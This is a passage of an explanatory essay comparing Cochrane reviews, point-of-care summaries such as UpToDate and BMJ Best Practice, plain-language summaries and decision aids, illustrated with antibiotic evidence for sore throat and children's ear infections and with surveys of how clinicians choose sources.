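# Point-of-care summaries and decision aids, and what AI safety guidance for engineers could take from them

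## What are these formats, and who is each one for?

Medical research reaches the people who act on it in several forms, most much shorter than the research itself. Doctors and nurses use point-of-care summaries, which are online references that give condensed, regularly updated answers for use while treating a patient. Plain-language summaries give patients and the public a short account of a review's findings. Decision aids set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help a person weigh them by what matters to them. All of these usually draw on a systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes the best-known reviews in the Cochrane Library.

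Suppose a doctor has ten minutes with an adult who has had a sore throat and a fever for two days and would like antibiotics. Whether to prescribe them is one of the most common clinical questions. *Streptococcal pharyngitis* (2024), an article in American Family Physician, reports more than 24 million diagnoses of pharyngitis (sore throat) a year in the United States.

### One sore throat, four documents

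If the doctor opens the full review, Cochrane's *Antibiotics for adults and children with sore throats* (2021), she gets the pooled results of 29 trials with 15,337 cases. Antibiotics cut the risk of still having a sore throat on day three by 30 per cent. They also lower the risk of some complications, including middle-ear infection and rheumatic fever, a rare illness that affects the heart. But 82 per cent of those who took a placebo or nothing had no symptoms after a week. Most of the trials date from the 1950s, when rheumatic fever was much more common, and few separated bacterial from viral infections. The trials reported harms so poorly that the reviewers gave no figure for them. The reviewers recommend no particular drug, dose or length of course, and they leave the decision to the clinician's judgement of the individual patient.

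A point-of-care summary starts from the patient instead. BMJ Best Practice's *Acute pharyngitis* has a treatment algorithm whose main instruction is to test first and give antibiotics only to patients whose rapid test or throat culture shows group A streptococcus ("strep"), the main bacterial cause that doctors treat. For an adult with a positive result, the page lists phenoxymethylpenicillin, 500 mg by mouth two or three times a day for ten days. It also lists other drugs for patients with a penicillin allergy and includes a warning against amoxicillin for patients who also have glandular fever, because of the risk of a rash. The page covers the Cochrane review in one sentence. Its named author is Donowitz (2024), a paediatrician at the University of Virginia. BMJ last updated the topic in November 2024 and last reviewed the evidence in September 2026.

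The advice to test is supported by figures that the doctor could easily miss in the overall result. *Treatment of acute pharyngitis in children*, a consensus statement by Italian medical societies, cites them from an earlier version of the Cochrane review. Doctors had to treat 6 strep-positive patients, or 21 strep-negative ones, for one more to be free of symptoms on day three.

The plain-language summary is about 350 words long and is on the same web page as the Cochrane abstract. Readers learn that people usually recover in three or four days, that antibiotics "probably reduced" the number with a sore throat after three days and after one week, and that antibiotics can cause diarrhoea and rash. The summary doesn't give the size of the benefit, so a patient wouldn't know whether antibiotics help one person in two or one in fifty.

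Those figures are the core of the decision aid, *Sore throat* (2023), a four-page document from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care for patient and doctor to use together. It presents two options, taking antibiotics and letting the infection get better by itself. Its drawings, with one circle for each person, show that with antibiotics 20 more people are better by day three and 7 more have problems such as vomiting, diarrhoea or rash. If the 20 is out of 100, it agrees with Cochrane's estimate that doctors need to treat fewer than six patients for one more to be free of a sore throat on day three. Cochrane had no figure for harms, so the aid's developers cite a separate review of amoxicillin trials. The last page lists questions for the patient, including whether they are clear about which benefits and harms matter most to them.

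The four formats differ in who reads them, which decision they support and how long they take to read. The times below are rough estimates based on document length.

| Format | Main reader | Decision it serves | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review | Researchers, guideline panels, clinicians with time to appraise evidence | Whether a treatment works, by how much, and how sure one can be | An hour or more |
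| Point-of-care summary | A clinician with a patient waiting | What to do for this patient now | A minute or a few |
| Plain-language summary | Patients and the public | Whether a treatment is worth asking about | About two minutes |
| Decision aid | A patient facing a choice, often with the clinician | Which option suits this person | Five to ten minutes; less for an encounter aid, a version of about one page for use during the visit |

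"Point-of-care summary" is the loosest of these labels, because publishers apply it to their own products. *A Review of Online Evidence-based Practice Point-of-Care Information Summary Providers* (Banzi, Liberati and colleagues, 2010) gives a definition that products can be tested against. It covers web-based medical compendia designed to give clinicians "predigested, rapidly accessible, comprehensive, periodically updated, and evidence-based information", and possibly guidance. Products must be updated at least every five years. The definition excludes online textbooks, which are not updated regularly, and guideline databases, on the ground that these contain recommendations rather than information. Recommendations and information are hard to separate in practice, as the penicillin dose above shows.

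Most writers use "decision aid" to mean a tool that helps a patient choose, but Banzi and colleagues use it for software that links a patient's record to the relevant evidence. Software that brings advice into the record, through alerts, reminders or links, is usually called clinical decision support.

### How sure, and how much

Two technical terms recur in all of these documents. One is GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation. Certainty means how confident one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate, and it is rated high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and raters mark it down for problems such as bias in the trials, results that disagree with each other, or too few participants. They rate each outcome separately, so one review can contain several ratings. In the sore throat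 review, the certainty of the evidence is high for headache at day three, moderate for the sore throat itself, and low for a rare kidney complication.

Cochrane's reviewers word their findings to match the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane's *Antibiotics for acute middle ear infection (acute otitis media) in children*, updated in 2023, reports that antibiotics "do not reduce" pain at 24 hours (high certainty). Compared with watchful waiting, immediate antibiotics "probably do not reduce" pain at three to seven days (moderate certainty) and "may not reduce" it at 11 to 14 days (low certainty). A reader who doesn't know this convention could easily mistake "probably" for an author's ordinary caution. A summary of findings table gives the absolute effect, the number of participants and the certainty of evidence for each main outcome.

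Recommendations are either strong or conditional (some panels write "weak" instead of "conditional"). A panel makes a strong recommendation when it expects nearly all well-informed patients to want the treatment, and a conditional one when it expects a fair number to refuse. The strength depends on more than the certainty of the evidence. A panel can be very sure that a benefit is small and still make a conditional recommendation because the harms are about as large. Decision aids are most useful for choices like this.

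The other piece of language is the difference between relative and absolute effects. A risk ratio is a relative measure: the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. The absolute effect is the change in how many people out of a stated number have the outcome, and one gets it by multiplying the risk without treatment by one minus the risk ratio. For pain on day three of a sore throat, and on days two to three of a child's ear infection, the sums are:

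- Sore throat: 56 in 100 × (1 − 0.70) = about 17 fewer in 100, or one patient in 6
- Ear infection: 17 in 100 × (1 − 0.71) = about 5 fewer in 100, or one child in 20

The risk ratios are Cochrane's. The starting risks are calculated from its figures for how many patients doctors must treat for one more to benefit. The 56 for sore throat is a minimum, because Cochrane gives that figure as "less than six". The relative effect is almost the same for both conditions, close to 30 per cent, but the absolute benefit is more than three times as large for sore throat. Antibiotics cause vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash in one in 14 children treated for earache, so they are more likely to cause a side effect than to relieve pain at two to three days.

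### The pyramid, and what each layer costs

Clinicians can find many versions of the same evidence, so they need a rule for which to open first. The standard rule is based on a pyramid of sources, which R. Brian Haynes of McMaster University proposed with four layers in 2001 and extended to five in 2006. DiCenso, Bayley and Haynes (2009) added a sixth in *Accessing pre-appraised evidence* ("pre-appraised" means that somebody has already filtered the research for quality). They advise clinicians to "begin your search at the highest possible layer" and to go down only when nothing there answers the question.

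Single studies form the base. Synopses of single studies are one level up. They are short digests, published in journals such as *ACP Journal Club*, that leave out most of the detail but add an editor's judgement that the study was good enough to be worth reading and a commentary on how it applies to practice. Syntheses, or systematic reviews, are the next level. They add all the other studies on the question, but they are longer and take a long time to produce.

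A synopsis of a synthesis is a short, readable summary of a systematic review. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) publishes one of the sore throat review, and it gives the benefit at one week as one patient in 18. DiCenso, Bayley and Haynes think a summary like this can often be enough to act on, though they point out that preparing it adds to the delay from preparing the review.

Summaries cover a whole clinical problem rather than a single question, and this layer includes both point-of-care summaries and guidelines. They put diagnosis, drug and dose in one place, but the reader may no longer be able to see how the advice follows from the evidence. DiCenso, Bayley and Haynes made this complaint about UpToDate, the best-known product of this kind. They said its publisher updated it regularly but the review process was "not explicit".

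The top layer is systems, meaning clinical decision support that matches evidence to the data in a patient's record. Nurse-led clinics in Britain, for example, had one for managing blood-thinning drugs. Few such systems existed in 2009, so most searches began one layer down. *Facilitating access to pre-processed research evidence in public health* sorts public health resources into the same six layers and lists none under systems.

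The sore throat documents show that these losses happen in practice. Cochrane's reviewers searched for trials up to April 2021 and published their review that December. The Australian decision aid has a review date of June 2023, and its next update was due in July 2025. Its developers fairly describe their source as the most up-to-date evidence, but they don't mention that most of the trials date from the 1950s. A patient might want to know that, because Cochrane's reviewers cannot tell whether bacterial resistance has changed how well the drugs work.

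Sources in the same layer can also disagree. NICE, which writes national guidelines for England, tells clinicians to use FeverPAIN or Centor, two scores based on symptoms and signs, to identify the patients likely to benefit from treatment. BMJ Best Practice advises against treating on a clinical diagnosis alone, without a laboratory result. A doctor who stops at one source, as the pyramid encourages, will not learn of the disagreement. DiCenso, Bayley and Haynes do add that users remain responsible for how they apply the evidence, and that the patients in the studies may not resemble their own.

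*EBHC pyramid 5.0 for accessing preappraised evidence and guidance* (Alper and Haynes, 2016) returned to five layers and made systematically derived recommendations a major type of information. This structure is closer to how point-of-care summaries work than a strict division between information and guidance. USC Libraries' *Evidence-Based Practice*, which teaches the newer version, places regularly updated summaries just below clinical decision support but cautions that they vary in quality, currency and coverage. The six-layer version is still used, for instance in CareSearch's *6S Evidence pyramid*.

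Medicine has another pyramid, which ranks types of study by how trustworthy they are and traditionally has systematic reviews at the top. Systematic reviews are only halfway up Haynes's pyramid because it is a guide to where a busy person should look first. In *New evidence pyramid*, Murad, Asi and colleagues (2016) propose treating reviews as tools for appraising and applying evidence instead of as the highest grade of evidence.

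The products are older than the theory. Burton Rose and Joseph Rush founded UpToDate in 1992. It covered only kidney medicine at first and has since added more than 20 other specialties. In 1996 Richard Smith, then editor of the BMJ, wrote that over the next decade doctors would need information sources that were electronic, drew on a large and valid database, and could answer complex questions. In 2008 Banzi and colleagues found 30 candidate products, 18 of which met their definition. BMJ launched BMJ Best Practice in 2009, the same year as the six-layer pyramid.

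An engineer deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release is in much the same position as the doctor with the sore throat patient. The relevant studies are long papers that researchers wrote mainly for each other, and the engineer has too little time to read them properly before the release date.

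## Why do clinicians open UpToDate and not a Cochrane review?

Clinicians raise roughly one question for every two patients they see, and they never look up about half of those questions. The best estimate comes from a systematic review by Del Fiol and colleagues, *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014). In 11 of the studies they found, researchers briefly interviewed clinicians after each patient visit and collected 7,012 questions, an average of 0.57 per patient. Clinicians pursued 51 per cent of the questions and found answers to 78 per cent of those they pursued. For 100 patients, that is 57 questions, 29 searches and 23 answers.

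These averages are rough. The 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data) are 0.38 to 0.77 for questions per patient, 36 to 66 per cent for questions pursued, and 67 to 88 per cent for answers found. Ellsworth, Homan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Point-of-Care Knowledge-Based Resource Needs of Clinicians* that individual studies in the review ranged from 0.16 to 1.85 questions per visit. The success rate in finding answers varied much less and was close to 80 per cent whatever the study method.

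The main barriers to searching for an answer were lack of time and doubt that a useful one exists. This doubt affects which source a clinician opens, because she has to decide whether to search before she knows whether an answer exists. Of the clinicians' questions, 34 per cent were about drug treatment and 24 per cent were about the possible causes of a symptom, physical finding or test result.

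Del Fiol and colleagues describe this pattern as fairly stable over time, even though online resources that could answer the questions had become widely available. Their literature search ended in May 2011, so the figures are old. In *How do junior medical officers use online information resources?*, Chong, Weightman and colleagues (2016) found that 94 per cent of the junior doctors who answered their survey in South Australia used online resources at least once a day, but they didn't ask how many questions the doctors did not pursue.

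### How large is UpToDate's lead?

People who write about evidence in medicine often assume that clinicians use summaries far more than Cochrane reviews, but few studies compare the two directly. *Clinical usefulness of library and information services in Japan* (Sakai, Sato and colleagues, 2018) does, using a 2016 survey of staff at seven hospitals. Respondents recalled one patient from the past six months for whom they had needed information, and ticked every resource they had used. Only 9.0 per cent of the staff surveyed replied. The table gives the percentage of respondents in clinical work who used each resource.

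| Resource | Physicians (275) | Residents (55) | Nurses (268) | All (598) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 80.4 | 65.5 | 7.1 | 46.2 |
| UpToDate | 40.4 | 65.5 | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| Cochrane Library | 10.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Clinical Evidence (BMJ) | 8.0 | 12.7 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| DynaMed | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Overall, about four times as many people used UpToDate as Cochrane, and the ratio was nearly the same among physicians. Among residents, who are doctors in specialist training, 36 used UpToDate and one used Cochrane. The true gap may be wider, since only five of the seven hospitals had UpToDate. Four nurses used UpToDate and four used Cochrane, while 60 per cent of nurses used printed books in Japanese.

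More of the physicians used Cochrane than used DynaMed or Clinical Evidence, so UpToDate's lead doesn't extend to point-of-care summaries in general, although Sakai and colleagues warn that some hospitals lacked some of the products. *Characterizing physicians’ information needs at the point of care* (Maggio, ten Cate and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of one academic hospital's web logs with a similar result. Staff there opened PubMed and UpToDate more than 150,000 times in 2011, but opened three other clinical references, including Clinical Evidence, only about 2,000 times in total.

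PubMed ranked first in Japan even though it is an index of journal articles and slow to search. Many of the physicians probably had no patient waiting, since 86 per cent had searched from their offices and only 20 per cent on the ward or in the clinic (they could tick both). PubMed also indexes Cochrane reviews, and some of those searches may have led to one.

Maggio and colleagues interviewed 22 specialists in internal medicine at Stanford and Utrecht about when they use UpToDate and when they use PubMed. The doctors mostly turned to UpToDate for practical points, such as a drug's half-life, and for what to do next once they knew the diagnosis. They preferred PubMed for rare conditions, for the newest findings and for checking a trial that a colleague had quoted. One doctor used PubMed all the time for research but couldn't remember ever using it during a patient's visit.

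In the most recent survey, *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, Aronoff and Mueller (2026) asked roughly 445 residents at the University at Buffalo in June 2025 which resources they used daily or weekly. Only 39 replied (8.8 per cent). Of these, 35 named UpToDate, 23 named OpenEvidence (an AI answer tool) and five named PubMed. The residents had no list to choose from, so their answers show what came to mind first. Cochrane isn't among the tools Aronoff and Mueller single out, though they cite an earlier study at the University of Tennessee in which residents and fellows consistently used UpToDate, PubMed and the Cochrane Library over sixteen years.

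The gap is much larger in the publishers' own figures. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, claims more than 650 million content views a year from over 3 million users. According to Cochrane's *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, readers opened the full text of its reviews and protocols 15.3 million times that year. The ratio is about 42 to one, but it doesn't measure bedside use, because a doctor may open several UpToDate pages for one patient and neither publisher separates clinicians treating patients from students and researchers. Wolters Kluwer's figures are also undated marketing claims. UpToDate's earlier fact sheet, *UTDA Facts* (2020), listed 1.9 million users and 605 million topic views. If topic views and content views are comparable, the average user now opens about a third fewer pages than before.

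### Where other sources come first

Clinicians often use local references more than UpToDate. In 2014, Chong and colleagues received survey replies from 142 of South Australia's 549 junior doctors (25.9 per cent). Of those who replied, 88 per cent had used UpToDate in the previous month, but only 23 per cent used it daily, compared with 60 per cent for the *Australian Medicines Handbook* and 40 per cent for the Australian *Therapeutic Guidelines*. They most often went online for information about medication, which a national drug handbook is designed to provide.

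Norway is a more striking case because national licences mean nobody there has to pay for UpToDate or BMJ Best Practice. Eggen, Tjensvoll and Nylenna (2014) compared their use in *Examining the Use of an Open Digital Health Library for Professionals*. A concise emergency handbook in Norwegian went online in September 2012, and in 2013 it had more page views than all the other point-of-care tools combined, though it covered only a fraction of their topics. Eggen and colleagues think the language mattered, and perhaps also that the handbook was practical and easy to use. The page views include those from the general public, who could also open the handbook.

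Many clinicians ask a colleague instead of opening UpToDate or a Cochrane review. In the survey of health personnel reported in *Public Access and Use of Health Research*, 83 per cent consulted other medical professionals every week, compared with 45 per cent for UpToDate and 32 per cent for original research articles. Use of UpToDate and Cochrane can also rise together, as it did among physicians and nurses in Taiwan between 2007 and 2011, after a national effort to promote evidence-based medicine (*Increasing utilization of Internet-based resources following efforts to promote evidence-based medicine*).

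### What fifty physicians wanted

The surveys show which sources clinicians choose but provide little evidence about why. Cook, Sorensen and colleagues (2013) give the most detailed account of the reasons in *Features of Effective Medical Knowledge Resources to Support Point of Care Learning*. They ran 11 focus groups with 50 physicians at an academic medical centre and four community sites, all within one American health system, the Mayo Clinic. A moderator asked each group what they would do if they were unsure how to manage one of a patient's several medical problems. Thirty-seven of the 50 physicians said they used UpToDate at least twice a week.

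Cook and colleagues used the transcripts to identify nine features of a useful reference. The middle column below is based on what the physicians said about UpToDate. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the sore throat review and how Cochrane publishes its work.

| Feature | UpToDate | A Cochrane review |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient: covers the topic, easy to search, brief | Broad and quick to search, but often too long | One question at a time, in a long document |
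| Part of the clinical workflow | Links from the patient record were still rare | A separate website |
| Credible, evidence-based and practical | Cites evidence and adds expert experience where evidence is incomplete | Strong on evidence, but often makes no recommendation |
| Familiar | For some, since their training | Absent from the published list of resources the groups discussed |
| Names a local expert to call | No | No |
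| Fits local procedures | No | No |
| Suits the type of question | General clinical questions; weaker on drug doses and some specialties | Whether a treatment works |
| Current | Physicians thought so | Depends on the date of the last search |
| Helps in educating patients | Useful when discussing treatments | Free plain-language summary, in several languages |

The main reasons doctors prefer UpToDate to Cochrane must be in the first four rows of the table. Local experts and local procedures can't explain the preference because neither source has them, and patient education can't because Cochrane does it well.

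**Coverage.** The physicians first wanted to know whether the answer would be there at all. One said he used UpToDate because if it didn't have the information, other places probably wouldn't either. Del Fiol and colleagues found that doubt about finding an answer was one of the main barriers to searching.

A Cochrane review answers one question about a clinical problem, whereas an UpToDate topic covers the problem itself. After reading the sore throat review, a doctor would still have to look up the drug and the dose elsewhere. Cochrane's stated purpose is to review the *effects* of health care, so the quarter of clinicians' questions that concern the cause of a symptom or finding are mostly outside its scope. Cochrane does have plenty of reviews. The Cochrane Library has over 9,500, according to Üsküdar University, a subscriber, and UpToDate had over 9,000 topics in 2014, according to Maggio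 and colleagues.

Cook's physicians called this problem the "keyhole effect". They were describing MD Consult, a collection of textbooks and articles whose search showed them only a narrow slice of a subject, so they had to piece the full answer together. A systematic review covers a narrow question by design, because reviewers could not otherwise find and appraise every relevant study.

The physicians complained that UpToDate was too long, but when forced to choose, nearly all of them preferred an answer that was too long to one that was too short. If a short answer left out what they needed, they would have to start again somewhere else. For example, only ten of the 50 reported regularly using AskMayoExpert, Mayo's own reference, even though it was concise, reflected local practice and, like UpToDate, was free to everyone in the groups. One physician said she didn't go there first because,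 unless she knew it had a section on her topic, she would lose time searching it before going to UpToDate anyway.

The Norwegian handbook seems to contradict this, since it was short, narrow and very popular. But clinicians may care less about how many topics a reference covers than about their chance of finding the one they need. A doctor on an emergency shift knows roughly what an emergency handbook contains before she opens it, but she would find it much harder to guess whether any of 9,500 separate reviews fits her patient.

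The groups liked references that put a short summary before the details. A Cochrane review already puts an abstract and a plain-language summary before the full text, so its length alone is probably not the main obstacle, but those summaries cover only the review's single question.

How long a search in UpToDate takes is uncertain. Wolters Kluwer gives the median session as about one minute, but doctors surveyed for *How residents and interns utilise and perceive the personal digital assistant* reported a median of five minutes to find an answer. Both figures could be right, because a session may end without an answer and people are poor judges of how long they spent on something.

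**Credibility.** Cochrane's greatest strength is the rigour of its methods, and it might seem that this should attract clinicians. Cook's physicians did want a credible source, but they mentioned credibility far less often than efficiency. Cook and colleagues concluded that physicians judge a reference when they first adopt it and implicitly trust it from then on. The subject came up mostly in connection with unfamiliar sources, such as a page found through Google. Physicians then checked whether the page agreed with what they already knew or with a second source, whether it cited studies, and who was behind it. (One physician was willing to accept drug companies' professional sites, on the ground that the US regulator reviews them.)

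A reference therefore has to be credible enough, but more rigour beyond that may win it few extra readers. This is bad for Cochrane, whose authors put most of their effort into rigour. It could also harm patients, because a doctor who stopped checking a reference years ago would not notice if its quality fell. The physicians rarely mentioned how up to date the information was, and Cook and colleagues could not tell whether the physicians assumed it was current or thought this mattered less.

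The physicians wanted practical advice even where the evidence ran out, as long as the author made clear that the advice went beyond it. One had looked up a complicated case of Bell's palsy, a sudden facial weakness. Studies showed that most patients shouldn't have antiviral drugs but were inconclusive for advanced cases. For those, the physician read in the reference that the drugs "may be worth considering", and thought its authors had protected themselves but had still gone far enough to be helpful.

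Cochrane reviewers often conclude that the evidence is insufficient because the trials are few or poor. In the sore throat review, they gave no figure for harms. Researchers planning the next trial need to know where the evidence falls short, and Cochrane counts identifying missing or poor evidence among its benefits to the public. But a doctor still has to treat her patient, and she learns only that the evidence is insufficient to answer her question.

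Some hospitals already had "infobuttons", links in the patient record that take a clinician to references on the patient's condition. Ellsworth and colleagues note that hospitals can link most references to almost any record system this way, so the technology doesn't prevent them from linking to Cochrane reviews, but a doctor who followed the link would still have to read the review.

All of this rests on what 50 physicians in one health system said in 2011 and 2012. Cook and colleagues didn't watch the physicians search, and they say their design could not show how much each feature matters compared with the others.

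### Subscriptions and habit

A less flattering explanation for UpToDate's popularity is that hospitals buy it and put it where doctors will see it. *Open Access to a High-Quality, Impartial, Point-of-Care Medical Summary Would Save Lives* reports that a personal subscription costs several hundred dollars, and quotes the company's claim that almost 90 per cent of academic medical centres in the United States rely on the product. Few doctors pay for such tools themselves. In Buffalo, two-thirds of the residents used hospital subscriptions to reach paid resources, nearly as many used the university library's, and only six bought their own. Most of the users in the personal digital assistant study would not have subscribed to UpToDate if their hospital had stopped paying. *Utilization and uptake of the UpToDate clinical decision support tool* (Kinengyere, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) observes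 that clinicians rarely use point-of-care tools where institutions have little money.

Ellsworth and colleagues surveyed 1,862 clinical staff at the Mayo Clinic, of whom 450 (24 per cent) replied. Fifty-seven per cent preferred synthesised sources and 13 per cent preferred original research. But UpToDate was the only synthesised source with a direct link on the library's homepage, and Ellsworth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a preference for synthesis from familiarity with UpToDate. The survey also offered "original research/reviews (PubMed)" as one choice and "synthesized (UpToDate)" as the other, so a respondent who liked systematic reviews, such as Cochrane's, might have ticked either.

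Access can't be the whole explanation, though. Buffalo's library provides VisualDx, a tool for diagnosis, but none of the residents listed it among the resources they used frequently. More than half of the residents were using OpenEvidence before the library had arranged access to it.

Cochrane reviews are also easier to access than many people assume. All of them are free 12 months after publication, and Cochrane says that over 3 billion people have immediate access to everything through national agreements and free access in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries. Many doctors still lack immediate access to new reviews, but that doesn't explain why so few open the old ones.

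Moorhead, Holzmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *In an Age of Open Access to Research Policies*, came closest to testing access by experiment. They gave 336 American physicians UpToDate and Stanford University's collection of about 9,000 journals, and logged what the physicians opened. In 11 months of full access, only 34 per cent opened any research articles, and those who did averaged about one a week. In the first and last months of the year, Moorhead and colleagues randomly assigned the physicians to full access or to articles that were already free. Physicians opened more articles with full access, but their use of UpToDate didn't change significantly, so they appear to have read research in addition to the summaries, not instead of them. The comparison of UpToDate use covers only 38 physicians. Some participants also forgot about the separate website that held the journals, which probably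 lowered the number of articles they opened.

Habit also plays a part, though its effect is harder to separate from that of quality. The physicians in Cook's study tended to have a favourite reference they had used since residency and were reluctant to try new ones. One remembered UpToDate as the best source for a quick answer at two in the morning and said, "I got trained into UpToDate, I guess." In Buffalo, 92 per cent of the residents heard about new resources from other residents and 10 per cent from librarians, and 25 of the 39 recommended UpToDate to the medical students they taught. A product popular with one year's residents therefore has an advantage with the next year's, whether or not it's still the best.

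Subscriptions and habit probably explain why doctors use UpToDate so much more than DynaMed, a similar product. They are a less convincing explanation of why doctors prefer a summary to a systematic review. The physicians in Cook's groups had practical reasons for that preference, and those reasons would remain even if a hospital put a Cochrane link on its homepage.

### Reviews as material for summaries

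Cochrane reviews can reach patients through people who read them and write the documents that clinicians open, so low use at the bedside need not mean that Cochrane has failed. For example, BMJ Best Practice, the AAFP and the Italian medical societies all used the sore throat review or an earlier version of it. Doctors who follow any of them are using Cochrane's work, but Cochrane's count of full-text views doesn't include this use.

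This also fits the advice that comes with the pyramid of sources, to use a systematic review only when nothing above it answers the question. On that view, low bedside use of systematic reviews is partly a sign that the sources above them are answering clinicians' questions.

Cochrane's own account of its purpose supports this argument only in part. The first public benefit it lists is combining the results of primary research in a single scientific paper. Getting evidence to the people who make decisions is a separate benefit, for which Cochrane relies on other formats, translations and partnerships. But it also says that health professionals depend on high-quality information to meet individual patients' needs, so it still aims to serve the doctor with a patient waiting. Even on Cochrane's own websites, plain-language summaries are more popular than the full text. They had 40.8 million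 unique views in 2024, over two and a half times the number of full-text views, and 92 per cent of those 40.8 million were in languages other than English.

The argument also depends on a steady supply of reviews. Cochrane published 280 new and updated reviews in 2024, down from 410 the year before, and attributes most of the fall to the workload of a new central editorial service. At the 2024 rate, it would take about 34 years to replace or update all 9,500 reviews. Many don't need updating, because the question is settled or nobody has run a new trial. For the rest, anyone writing a summary has to rely on an old search or look for newer studies themselves.

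She also has to find the right review and report it accurately, and we can't tell from usage figures whether she did. A doctor who opens only the summary can't easily notice an omission, such as the age of the trials in the Australian decision aid.

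## How is a point-of-care summary written, updated and checked?

The publishers of UpToDate, DynaMed and BMJ Best Practice describe on their websites how they find research and turn it into advice. At all three, medical specialists and in-house editors produce the text together, staff watch for new studies, and editors grade the evidence or the advice. The three differ most in who writes the first draft and how much of the text an outsider reads before publication. These descriptions are also marketing, and independent researchers have checked them only occasionally.

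### From topic list to date stamp

At UpToDate, each specialty has an editor-in-chief, a prominent clinician who draws up the list of topics with help from an in-house physician called a deputy editor. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Editorial Policy*, last reviewed in June 2025, section editors then recruit specialists to write the topics. The deputy editor and section editor suggest changes so that the text answers common questions and gives clear guidance. The finished topic lists the author's name, affiliation and declared interests. The policy bars authors from using generative AI to write or maintain their topics, but in-house staff may use approved AI tools for jobs such as assigning keywords and improving search.

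EBSCO, which publishes DynaMed, has its own staff do more of the writing. A topic editor, typically a physician who still sees patients, supplies a clinical framework. The in-house team searches the literature and develops the topic, and the topic editor reviews the result. BMJ Best Practice commissions practising specialists, mainly to help its editors keep topics up to date. Its topics are usually 2,000 to 3,000 words long, which would take most of a ten-minute appointment to read.

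Staff then have to notice when new research makes the text wrong. UpToDate's editors follow more than 450 journals, and DynaMed's follow a similar number of journals and guideline organisations. DynaMed also uses ratings from McMaster University, where a network of over 8,000 clinicians scores and comments on new articles. At BMJ Best Practice, information specialists look mainly for new guidelines and systematic reviews, pharmacists read drug regulators' alerts every day, and editors check whether journals have retracted papers that a topic cites. BMJ Best Practice updates its most popular topics most often, so its page on a rare disease may well have gone longer without an update than its page on sore throat.

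Editors next appraise each study by looking for design flaws that could have biased the result. DynaMed prints the resulting rating beside each piece of evidence. Level 1 evidence is likely to be reliable, level 2 is scientific but doesn't meet the criteria for level 1, and level 3 has no direct bearing on what happens to patients. A large, careful trial that measured only blood cholesterol would be level 3, because cholesterol is a laboratory value that patients don't feel. EBSCO removes weaker studies from a topic once better ones supersede them. UpToDate's authors may rely on a systematic review if a current, high-quality one exists. Otherwise, they summarise the main studies themselves.

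After appraising the evidence, UpToDate and DynaMed both use GRADE for their recommendations. UpToDate gives each graded recommendation a number for its strength and a letter for the quality of the evidence, from A (high) to C (low). Strong recommendations are grade 1 and use the words "we recommend", while weak ones are grade 2 and use "we suggest". Most of UpToDate's recommendations are grade 2, so a doctor who reads "we suggest" as a polite form of "we recommend" will often overestimate how firm the advice is.

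A strong recommendation at UpToDate usually requires at least moderate-quality evidence on every critical outcome. GRADE's own guidance likewise advises against strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, except in five kinds of situation where one may be justified. *UpToDate adherence to GRADE criteria for strong recommendations* reports more than 9,400 graded recommendations in UpToDate. These cover only treatment and screening, so advice on diagnosis is not graded.

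UpToDate's editors also try to make a specific recommendation when there are no good studies, relying on their experts' experience and on biological reasoning. Wolters Kluwer presents this as a deliberate difference from products that make no recommendation in such cases. The physicians in Cook's focus groups also wanted specific recommendations when good studies were lacking. DynaMed's editors have a stricter check on strong recommendations. An editor trained in research methods who took no part in the drafting must confirm that the evidence supports each one, and all the editors must agree on its wording and strength.

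Outside review is less complete than a reader might expect. BMJ Best Practice sends every new topic to at least two outside experts, but only its own senior editors and pharmacists review later updates. At UpToDate, the author, deputy editor and section editor review everything, but anonymous outside reviewers read only "selected topics". A new paragraph in an old topic can therefore reach clinicians before anyone outside the editorial team has read it. BMJ Best Practice says that the reviewers credited on its ear infections topic have read the content at least once during the topic's history, and that one of them has since died.

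BMJ Best Practice's sore throat topic has two date stamps almost two years apart, one for the last update and one for the last review of the evidence. Both can be accurate, since editors may look for new studies and decide that nothing needs to change. But readers can't tell from either date which sentences are new.

### Where the answer sits on the page

A summary should give its recommendation first and the evidence underneath, for readers who want to check it. An older page for family doctors on middle-ear infections, *Should you use antibiotics to treat acute otitis media in children?*, does this in a few lines. Its answer begins "in most cases, no", and every statement after that has its own grade. The advice against routine antibiotics gets an A because it comes from a systematic review, while the dose of amoxicillin gets a C because it comes from expert consensus.

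The large products follow the principle less strictly. Hilton (2025), in *DynaMed*, compared the topics on alcohol use disorder in DynaMed and BMJ Best Practice. The DynaMed topic opens with a section called "Overview and Recommendations" and covers background, diagnosis and detailed management later. The BMJ topic opens with a summary, then covers theory and diagnosis before management. UpToDate puts its graded recommendations at the end of the topic, so a doctor in a hurry has to know to skip there. It also has shorter formats, such as flow charts and panels of key points, which the system prompts editors to review when they revise a topic.

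Andrews, Mehta and colleagues (2017) judged in *Staying afloat in a sea of information* that UpToDate's articles, written in continuous prose, tend to be too long to read while a patient waits. They preferred DynaMed's bullet points for speed, but found that DynaMed covered only about a third as many topics.

Readers can reach the evidence in stages. In BMJ Best Practice, a reference opens as a pop-up with a link to the abstract. Some topics also have tables that rate the evidence and panels that give the reasons for important recommendations. DynaMed links the statements in its overviews to the studies behind them.

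### What happens to the ear infection review

The Cochrane review of antibiotics for children's ear infections is a good example of how results move through these layers. Its reviewers pooled 13 placebo-controlled trials with 3,401 children, and last searched for trials in February 2023. Käypä hoito's *Antibiotics versus placebo for acute otitis media in children* (2024), a page from Finland's national guidelines, converts the main results into numbers per 1,000 children, as a summary of findings table does. The differences in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it.

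| Outcome | Placebo, per 1,000 | Antibiotics, per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 24 hours | 426 | 379 (332 to 431) | 47 fewer |
| Pain at 2 to 3 days | 159 | 113 (92 to 140) | 46 fewer |
| Pain at 4 to 7 days | 248 | 189 (124 to 283) | 59 fewer |
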